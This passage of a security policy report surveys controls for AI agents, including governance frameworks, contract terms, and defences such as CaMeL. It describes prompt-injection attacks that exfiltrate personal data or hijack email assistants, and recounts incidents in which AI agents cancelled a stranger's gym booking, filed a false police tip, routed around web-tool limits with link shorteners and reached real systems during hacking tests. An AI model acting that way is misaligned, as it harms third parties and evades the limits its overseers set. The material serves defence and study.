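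The other document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reached version 1.5 in the same month. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* catalogues 18 risks and 94 controls in the framework, and lists bias, privacy, transparency and legal compliance among its subjects as well as cybersecurity. The framework therefore has a much wider scope than the joint guidance. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants could have perfect credentials and still discriminate against older people, which is a matter for a governance framework rather than a policy decision point.

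This split is sensible, but it can leave gaps inside a company. The security team may work through CSA's addendum while the legal team works through IMDA's framework, and neither team decides who approves an agent's access to staff records. One person should be responsible for each agent under both documents.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, wrote a joint paper on applying zero trust to systems built on language models. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the paper's main recommendations, including limiting the systems' access rights, making their decisions transparent and putting critical decisions under human supervision. Although ANSSI's page is dated 2026, the paper had appeared by August 2025, when Privacy Daily covered it in *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for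 LLM Design* (2025). That article named the French data protection authority, CNIL, as the co-author instead of ANSSI.

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI published zero trust principles for language models about nine months before the joint guidance recommended zero trust for agents. Their principles cover all systems built on language models, from chatbots that only answer questions to agents that pay bills. The joint guidance is about agents, so it has to go further on credentials, which a chatbot may never need.

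### Agents that belong to different organisations

Nearly all of this advice tells one organisation how to secure its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, August 2026 guidance from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, instead starts from the idea that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system. Errors can grow as agents pass them along. Agents may also begin to collude without being told to. For example, the sales agents of three paper suppliers might each learn to match the others' prices, so that a procurement agent could not find a cheaper offer.

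No credential check would catch this, because every agent would be genuine and would stay within its permissions. The department also points out that when agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation's controls reach all of them. The company can revoke its own agent's token, but it can't make Northfield keep logs or stop Northfield's agent from delegating a job. For that it needs Northfield's agreement, usually in a contract, or a regulator with authority over both companies.

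### NIST's overlays for agents

The United States may end up with the most precise requirements, but they aren't ready. Federal rules require US agencies to choose security controls for their information systems from SP 800-53, a large catalogue published by NIST. NIST also publishes three baselines, which are standard selections of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

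An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of technology. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with extra guidance. In practice an overlay can add a control, remove one, explain one, or fill in a value that the catalogue leaves blank. For the procurement agent, an overlay might do four things:

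1. **Add a control.** SP 800-53 has a control, IA-9, under which services and applications must identify themselves and authenticate before they communicate. The standard baselines leave it out. An overlay could add it, so that every agent needs its own identity.
2. **Fill in a time.** IA-5 requires organisations to refresh credentials after a period that they choose. An overlay could set fifteen minutes for an agent's payment token.
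3. **Fill in a list of actions.** AU-10 calls for evidence of who performed certain actions, including actions by a process working on a person's behalf. An overlay could name payments and changes to suppliers' bank details.
4. **Explain a control.** AC-6 requires least privilege. An overlay could describe how to apply it to an agent whose next step nobody can predict.

These examples are hypothetical. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases for overlays: single agents, groups of agents, generative models, predictive models and advice for developers. As of 20 October 2026, it listed no draft for either agent use case. The only outline came out in January and covers predictive AI, which estimates, for example, whether a customer will repay a loan. NIST (2026) plans to turn that outline into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A.

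The project seems to be running late. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and planned to cover one use case at a time. If it keeps to that plan, an agency that wants an overlay for agents could wait a long time. In October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order on "SI".

NIST also runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched in February 2026 to support standards for secure agents that can work with one another. The initiative itself imposes no requirements.

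### What binds government agencies

None of the three documents in the table binds a US federal agency. CISA can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow, but it published the joint guidance as advice. The overlays will not automatically bind anyone either. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

The underlying catalogue of controls already binds federal agencies that use AI agents. An agency that runs a procurement agent has to control access to its payment system and keep audit records, because the rules for that system still apply when software replaces a clerk. An assessor can ask for evidence of these controls today, but has no agreed answer to questions such as how long an agent's token should last.

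Australia can turn advice into requirements more directly. Its Protective Security Policy Framework, which is mandatory for most central government bodies, requires them to apply ASD's Information Security Manual. ASD also writes the voluntary advice on agents, so it could make a recommendation mandatory for those bodies by adding a control to the manual. In its paper on AI in cyber defence, ASD already tells organisations to start from a baseline aligned with the manual, according to Digital Watch.

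The Department of Home Affairs, which runs the framework, can also send advisories directly to government bodies. In a 2026 advisory, it told them to fix long-neglected security basics and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay secure, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advisory was about attacks that use AI, not agents' credentials, but basics such as removing old accounts would help with both.

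The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary. It became the basis for a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners list both as further reading. The code is older than most agents now in use, but under it, developers and operators should limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs.

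The code is voluntary, but many of its provisions use "shall", so a supplier that claims to follow the code has to meet each of those provisions. The joint guidance has no such wording, so a company could adopt half of its recommendations and still claim, more or less truthfully, to follow it.

### Where laws already apply

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its duties take effect in phases over several years. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging, human oversight and protection against attacks. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count, while one that pays invoices probably would not. The Act does not specify how to issue a token or record a delegation in either case.

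Older laws may matter more to the procurement agent. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, including who has access to them. These laws can apply to agents without mentioning them. If a bank's agent leaks customers' records because it was using a key that never expired, the bank cannot defend itself by saying the law was written for people and ordinary programs.

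A regulator deciding whether a company's security was "appropriate" can look at what national cyber security agencies were recommending at the time, even though their guidance is voluntary. The joint guidance does not settle the question, but a company would find it hard to defend giving an agent broad access to its finance system after six agencies had published a warning about almost exactly that.

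### How a contract turns advice into a requirement

Governments can also make security guidance binding on their suppliers through purchasing rules. The US government has long used SP 800-53 in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, and UK departments require a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some contracts. A department could likewise require suppliers to follow guidance on agents without waiting for a new law.

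Suppose a department wants to buy the procurement agent as a service. It likes the recommendation that credentials should expire when the job is complete, but it can't simply copy that sentence into the contract, because the two sides could argue for months about when a job is complete. It could write the requirement like this:

1. A payment token lasts no more than five minutes and covers one payment.
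2. The token issuer refuses to renew a token once the department has closed the job.
3. The supplier keeps the issuer's logs for two years and lets the department's auditor read them.
4. Every quarter, the auditor presents an expired token to the payment system and confirms that the system rejects it.
5. If the test fails, the supplier suspends payments by the agent until it has fixed the fault.
6. The supplier puts the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors whose tools hold or use the agent's tokens.

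The last item is easy to leave out. In the agencies' scenarios, the attacker gets in through a minor tool or another company's scheduling component, and the department has no contract with the maker of either.

Some recommendations are much harder to turn into something an auditor can test. The joint guidance calls for privileges at the "narrowest possible level", which an auditor cannot measure. The department could instead list the agent's permitted actions and have the auditor try several that are not on the list. Trust scores would be even harder to test because they come with no formula.

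A contract that refers to the joint guidance should specify the edition. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security modified its web edition on 10 September, seven weeks after issuing it. Formal guidance will replace the UK's interim advice, and if a contract requires a supplier to follow "current NCSC advice", the supplier's obligations could change when that happens. The supplier may reasonably ask for time to adapt and for a higher price.

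Contracts that require a token issuer, signed orders and a yearly audit are harder on small suppliers. A large cloud company can spread the cost over thousands of customers, but a firm with ten staff may decide not to bid. A department can reduce this effect by requiring the full set of controls only where an agent can spend money, change records or read sensitive data. An agent that answers questions about library opening hours, for example, doesn't need a signed command for every reply.

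## What the controls do and do not stop in known incidents and tests

Whether these controls are worth adopting depends on what goes wrong. Published incidents involving AI agents have three main causes: someone steals a credential, an outsider manipulates the agent with text, or the agent makes a mistake or exceeds its task without anyone prompting it. A control that stops a thief from using a stolen credential may not stop an agent from cancelling the wrong booking.

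Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 cover all three causes. Nobody has rerun them with the recommended controls in place, so any judgement about what a control would have prevented is an inference from what companies, researchers and reporters disclosed.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so it had OAuth tokens for their accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of this data between 8 and 18 August 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

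The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to get into a very small number of email accounts.

With the chat agent's tokens, the attackers could access Salesforce directly, without having to deceive the agent. Human approval of the agent's actions and defences against prompt injection would therefore have made no difference.

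Proof of possession might have prevented the data theft. But Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the attackers got the tokens, so the attackers may have been able to take the private keys too. The attackers also had refresh tokens, which would have reduced the benefit of short token lifetimes.

A simple check on network addresses might also have stopped the attackers. Some of their requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and others from rented cloud machines. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused these requests.

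Because permissions were narrow, the attackers could reach only the email accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. In Salesforce, they could query support cases, users, accounts and sales opportunities. A customer that had given Drift access only to sales opportunities would have lost much less data.

### A web page that extracted personal details

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) demonstrated a prompt injection against Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Claude can keep a summary of what it has learned about a user and search the user's old conversations. Paul built a website that got Claude to send his name, employer and home town to a server he controlled, while the conversation on his screen looked normal.

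This was a consumer assistant, and Paul attacked only himself. But many workplace assistants also combine private records, text from strangers and access to the web.

Anthropic had designed the web tool to be read-only and limited which addresses it could open. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, explains that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and Paul used this loophole to get the data out. Even a read-only tool can send information, because opening a page tells the site's owner which address the visitor requested.

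A certificate, a short-lived token or a signature would not have stopped the leak, because Claude was the genuine assistant and was acting for the genuine user. An allow list of websites would have stopped it, but would also have blocked most of the web. A less drastic rule would block unfamiliar sites once the assistant has looked at private data, much like the Coalition for Secure AI's "tainted" mark.

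The joint guidance recommends human approval for sending data out of the network. That would cover this case if the company counted opening a page as sending data, but users would then have to approve every page. Checking the site beforehand might not have helped either, because the site showed the malicious text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on an agent that overstepped with no attacker involved. Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a Claude model, to book a gym class. According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), the agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

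Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. It told him what it had done. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't put the other customer back.

The booking system apparently did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. This ordinary authorisation check would have prevented the harm, whatever the agent tried. Without it, a person with some technical skill could have done the same thing. Only the gym or its software supplier, not Andrew, could add the check.

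Andrew could have used an agent that asked for approval before cancelling anything. He would probably have noticed the mistake if the request said "cancel another customer's place" and not "update waiting list".

The Australian Signals Directorate responded by repeating its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). That advice wouldn't have helped here, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The risk came from what the agent could do in the booking system, which Andrew had no way of knowing.

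The directorate gave more useful advice to online services. It warned them that agents may find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale, and recommended that they scan software for flaws and use appropriate authentication. But authentication alone would not have protected the customer at the top of the list.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page did not describe the perpetrator.

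Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

Anthropic's instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action its author forgot is blocked rather than allowed.

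Restricting credentials would not have stopped the false tip, since anyone can use a public tip form. Longer instructions might not have stopped it either. Fortune describes a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A gateway that held every form until a person approved it would have prevented both incidents, because it would not have depended on the model following instructions.

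The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

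Link shorteners can hide where a link leads, so a company that relies on an allow list needs a gateway that checks the final address as well as the one the agent first requests.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company's new monitoring tools blocked every case it had described. This is encouraging, but blocking workarounds that nobody has seen yet is a harder test. Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many runs it checked, so outsiders cannot calculate how often Claude uses such workarounds.

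### Security tests with an open internet connection

More serious incidents occurred during tests of Claude's hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment online.

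These cases fit the third cause only loosely. The testers had asked Claude to attack systems, and it attacked real ones partly because its instructions wrongly said there was no internet access. The most useful control would have been a network that blocked every outside connection by default, with a test to confirm that it did.

The incidents were logged but not discovered quickly. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which came to light only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

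### Comparing the incidents

The table shows the likely effect of the main controls in each case.

| Control | Drift tokens | Personal details | Gym waiting list | False tip | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Limited the harm | No difference | No difference | No difference | Unclear |
| Proof of possession | Prevented it, unless the thief also had the keys | No difference | No difference | No difference | Unclear |
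| Authorisation of each action | Limited the harm | Prevented it, with a rule on private data and web access | Prevented it, if the gym made the check | Prevented it, with a rule on forms | Prevented it, if the rule covered connections |
| Human approval | No difference | Doubtful | Probably prevented it | Probably prevented it | Impractical at this scale |
| Restricted network access | Prevented it | Prevented it | No difference | Prevented it, but also the task | Prevented it |

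Signed commands would have made a difference only in the Drift incident, where they would have had roughly the same effect as proof of possession. None of the five incidents depended on a long chain of delegation, so they provide little evidence about expiry times and grant records.

Checking each action would have helped in all five cases, but only if someone had already written the right rule. For example, few people before July would have thought of a rule against cancelling strangers' gym reservations.

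Five cases are too few to show how common each cause is. Four of them involve Claude models, partly because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, and companies that don't search theirs will have fewer incidents to report.

### How often prompt injection works

Controlled tests give a better idea of how easily outside text can manipulate an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models.

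In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. In one scenario, the participant had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

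An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Software normally checked the action, and a language model scored the answer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |
| Share of all attempts | 3.2% |
| Share of attempts that participants submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| Most resistant model (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.5% of attempts |
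| Least resistant model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5% of attempts |

All 13 models failed at least some of the time. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

Even a 0.5% attack success rate is high for an agent that can send money, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 emails would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, ten emails would give a 59% chance. In the competition, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

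A real attacker would have a harder time than the competition's participants, who could see the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in real life. An attacker might do better over several exchanges, which the competition did not test. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

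The rule about concealment matters for human oversight because Alice would have missed thousands of these attacks if she had read only the agent's own summary. She needs to see the gateway's record of the action itself.

### Why the NCSC expects the problem to persist

The best-known British analysis is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In it, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

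In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely by sending their own command separately from the user's input, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation. They predict what comes next from all the text in their context, whether it came from a legitimate user or an attacker.

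David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise its instructions or by marking outside text as data. Blocking known phrases is less effective because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

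This is a strong argument about models that read instructions and data together, but it doesn't mean every attack on an agent must succeed. David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do, whatever the model has read. One suggested rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of an outsider when it processes that outsider's text. Northfield Paper can't make payments from the company's account, so an agent that has just read Northfield's invoice shouldn't be able to either.

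A company that followed this rule strictly could no longer let its agent pay invoices, but the agent could still prepare orders for a separate program to check and pay. David C says the task may not suit a language model if the company can't accept the remaining risk.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts much of this advice into practice. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. For the procurement agent, it would work roughly as follows.

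1. Ben asks the agent to pay invoice 1207. A planning model sees his request but not the invoice, and writes a short program: open the invoice, find the account and the amount, make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the account number and the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software applies the company's policies. One policy might require the account number to match the supplier register.

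Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's contracts to a stranger. The second model is as easy to fool as before, but the attack fails because that model can't send email and the program has no step that does.

The fake invoice for account 8820 is different because it needs no extra step. The second model returns the fraudster's account number, and the program pays that account. Only the policy in step 4 can stop the payment.

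*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL that show how much its security depends on these policies. With policy checks turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agents could complete far fewer tasks. The paper also reports near-perfect security without this loss for a different design, Randori, which suggests that the loss is avoidable.

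### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. They planted a malicious instruction in the database, then asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack.

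The first two agents followed their original plans. The coordinating agent then included the summary, which contained the malicious instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as sending them to Julie.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The failure came from losing the record of where the text originated, much as a company loses track of authority when a token doesn't name the agents it passed through.

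Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, in which one agent sends instructions and any outside data to another through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. They tested it with five models on a benchmark they adapted for groups of agents.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

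Protecting each agent separately accounted for nearly all the improvement on this benchmark. But the attack on the job applicants' data exploited a gap that most of the benchmark's attacks probably didn't, and an attacker who knew about it could succeed much more often than 0.2% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers have defeated other defences whose reported attack success rate was once zero.

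These tests used CaMeL without policies, so the low rates apply to attacks that try to change what the agents do. They don't show that CaMeL would reject a false account number. This probably also explains why *The LLMbda Calculus* found so many successful attacks with the policies off.

### The cost in completed tasks

A company that adopts such a design should expect its agents to finish less work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences with newly generated attacks as well as a fixed set. On two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fewer than 3% of the generated attacks succeeded against CaMeL or a related defence called DRIFT. But agents using these defences completed only about 39% to 60% of their tasks, even without an attack.

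Part of the loss comes from planning without seeing the data. Like flight plans, this works badly for open-ended jobs such as tracing a missing delivery. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, but that the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. Results from small models may therefore overstate the loss for a company that uses the strongest ones.

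CaMeL is also more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the older model GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text for a typical task as an agent with no defence. For an agent that pays invoices, running costs nearly three times as high may still be small compared with one fraudulent payment of £4,800.

Some tasks remain unsafe under all these designs. In one test, the user tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. The agent can't separate instructions from data because the user has asked it to treat the data as instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems have trouble with the same few cases, including a payment directed by a document, and describes this as a limit of the whole approach. Paying invoices comes close to that limit. The company can keep Northfield's invoice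 from triggering an email or a change to the supplier register, but the invoice still has to influence the payment.

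## How security practitioners judge the guidance

Most of practitioners' public comments on securing AI agents are in their replies to two NIST consultations in early 2026. These replies predate the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, so they apply to it only where it gives the same advice.

One consultation was a request for information (RFI) on agent security in general, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It drew more than 80 substantive comments in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a digest from the think tank Technology Policy Institute. The other consultation, on the agent identity concept paper, drew the more than 600 formal responses that Galluzzo reports.

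The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses to the concept paper. NIST also used the responses in its August blog post about shared passwords, long-lived keys and other old habits. But NIST chose the post's topics, so the post doesn't show how many respondents raised each one.

Many respondents sell something that NIST could recommend. Wallsten and Lam note that several are pushing their own designs as the foundation for agent identity. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed an agent naming system built on domain names. Okta, which sells sign-in software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". These companies also know a lot about how identity systems fail, so their advice deserves attention, especially where people with nothing to sell agree with it.

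### Whether to extend the existing standards

Commenters on the RFI most often said that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one for agents. Wallsten and Lam list Amazon, Microsoft and the telecoms association USTelecom among the supporters of this position. Beaudet and Rufrano, writing for the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, agreed that the building blocks "need to be extended, not reinvented".

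NIST's official *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more qualified view. It found widespread agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting for agents.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, wrote after an IETF meeting that standards bodies have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. In Flanagan's view, agents bring back the "less adequately resolved" problems at greater speed and scale. For example, engineers were still drafting standards for delegation between organisations in late 2026.

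A minority of practitioners want a new architecture for agents. Aegis Labs (2026) argued in its response to the concept paper that existing identity systems, designed for people and service accounts, do not fit agents well. It wants NIST to treat agents as a third class of actor with their own authorisation model. A reader of NIST's post who works at Hushmesh also called for a new architecture, in which outsiders could use cryptography to verify an agent's operators, key management and other dependencies. Aegis Labs and Hushmesh each have their own design to promote.

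In the procurement agent example, each side seems to be partly right. The payment system can check the agent's certificate, the expiry time of its token and the signature on its order without predicting what the agent will do next. For these checks, existing standards work about as well for an agent as for a payroll program.

Permissions are harder because an administrator knows which records a payroll program needs each month, but not which contracts an agent will have to read to find out why a bill looks too high. The administrator can use existing standards to express a narrow permission, but not to work out what it should be. Defining a new class of actor would not solve this either, unless it came with a better way to write the rule.

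The commenters broadly agreed that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is a foundation but incomplete for agents. It mainly covers people. A new customer can show a passport and then register a phone for signing in, but a sub-agent has no passport and may exist for only five minutes.

DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026), in *NIST and AI agents*, argue that agent identity is several problems, including identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication. Their company, 1Password, is developing its own architecture for agent identity, but separating these problems helps buyers, because a product might enrol every agent in a registry and still be unable to tell whether an attacker has modified one.

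### No ranking and few thresholds

The agencies make dozens of recommendations in the joint guidance but do not rank them. They also leave out most of the numbers an engineer would need, such as how long a token should last. A company with one security engineer can't tell from the guidance whether to begin with attestation or with revoking old API keys.

There is demand for more detail. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters saw a role for government in offering implementation guidance. The trade associations, however, mostly want guidance to stay voluntary and non-prescriptive. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies that would bear much of the cost of strict rules, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes".

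The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) makes the more practical objection that teams will cut corners if the requirements are too burdensome. It asks NIST to direct organisations towards emerging standards such as transaction tokens, instead of imposing mandates. The foundation is a non-profit standards body, but some of its members sell identity products. Sarah Cecchetti, who chairs the group that wrote the response, works for the identity security company Semperis.

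The agencies could have put their recommendations in order without setting fixed thresholds. An argument against such thresholds is that a single token lifetime would be difficult to choose, because the right one depends on the job.

According to Wallsten and Lam, commenters on the RFI most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation, and controls that operate while the agent is running. Practitioners' agreement on this combination doesn't show that it works best, and they still disagree about the details.

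Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants agents to run in virtual machines. Containers on the same computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out of its container and reach everything else on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. NIST's August post gives a tightly controlled container as an example of a sandbox. That may be enough for an agent that formats spreadsheets, but Cognition's argument is stronger for an agent that runs code from unknown sources.

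Detailed standards could also affect competition. Wallsten and Lam point out that other companies will have to build against whichever identity design NIST chooses, which gives its inventor a lasting advantage. They don't consider capture by one company a serious problem at present, because the commenters work on many parts of agent systems and no part is concentrated enough for one company to control the outcome.

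ACT, a trade association for app makers, raised a more immediate concern for small developers when it warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of a very large cloud company.

Wallsten and Lam add that a voluntary NIST standard is likely to become a benchmark in negligence cases and a condition of insurance. If NIST recommended tokens that last no more than fifteen minutes, an insurer might refuse to cover a company whose tokens lasted twenty, even if its other controls were excellent. This is a good reason for NIST to explain any number it sets and to say when an organisation can reasonably choose a different one.

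### Is the restriction to low-risk tasks realistic?

Princeton researchers gave NIST a good reason for caution. According to Wallsten and Lam's summary, the researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and contrasted this with the reliability of the agents available at the time.

The table shows what such figures would mean for a procurement agent that takes 400 actions a day, 20 days a month. It assumes that errors are independent and that reliability is the share of individual actions the agent gets right.

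| Reliability | Wrong actions a month | 20-step jobs with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | 81.8% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 98.0% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 99.8% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 99.98% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would still make a mistake in nearly one of every five 20-step jobs. A company can tolerate that if the mistakes are badly worded emails, but if they are mistaken payments, it needs a gateway that catches nearly all of them.

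The argument against the restriction is that many organisations have already gone further. SpruceID, which builds identity infrastructure, writes that organisations use agents to maintain code, orchestrate business processes and make decisions at scale. Egan and Withers work for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that does not sell identity products. In *Agent Security RFI*, they told NIST that agents used to finish quickly with people meaningfully involved, but that long autonomous runs and sprawling interactions between agents are increasingly common.

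Defenders also want to use agents on sensitive systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes, in its account of a joint RFI response by the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, that agents are especially useful in cybersecurity because threats are growing and agents work quickly. An agent that isolates an infected server overnight could prevent a great deal of damage, but that is not a low-risk task.

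These observations show that the agencies' advice comes too late for many readers, who need to know which controls to add to an agent that already pays invoices. They do not refute the advice, because a practice can be common and still unsafe.

Several companies proposed a middle course: more human oversight as an agent's autonomy and the stakes increase. Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, gave NIST the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. The joint guidance also calls for approval of high-impact actions. An organisation that follows this advice can give an agent some valuable work without letting it complete the most dangerous step alone.

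### Identity is not authority

NIST's readers objected that a system can identify an agent correctly and still let it do the wrong thing. The objection is sound, but it applies more to vendors who present agent identity as a complete solution than to the joint guidance, in which the agencies also ask for narrow permissions, a check on every request and human approval.

The RFI comments largely support that approach. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, were among those who told NIST that at least one layer of enforcement must be deterministic and sit outside the model. Deterministic software gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. The gateway that compares an account number with the supplier register is an example, because no wording in an invoice can make it treat 8820 as a match for 3391.

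The Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and keeps changing the attack to defeat it. This rate is far higher than those in the Gray Swan competition, but the figures are not directly comparable.

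The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that access control leaves some risk that an organisation can address only while the agent is running. It recommends that NIST treat oversight as a separate technical layer. It also suggests exploring "risk budgets", which would limit an agent's total exposure over a long job, and ways to measure how far the agent has drifted from its original purpose.

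A risk budget for the procurement agent might work like this:

1. The company gives the agent 100 points a day.
2. Reading an email from outside costs 1 point, and an ordinary payment costs 5.
3. A payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed costs 40.
4. When the next action would exceed the budget, the gateway holds it and asks Ben.

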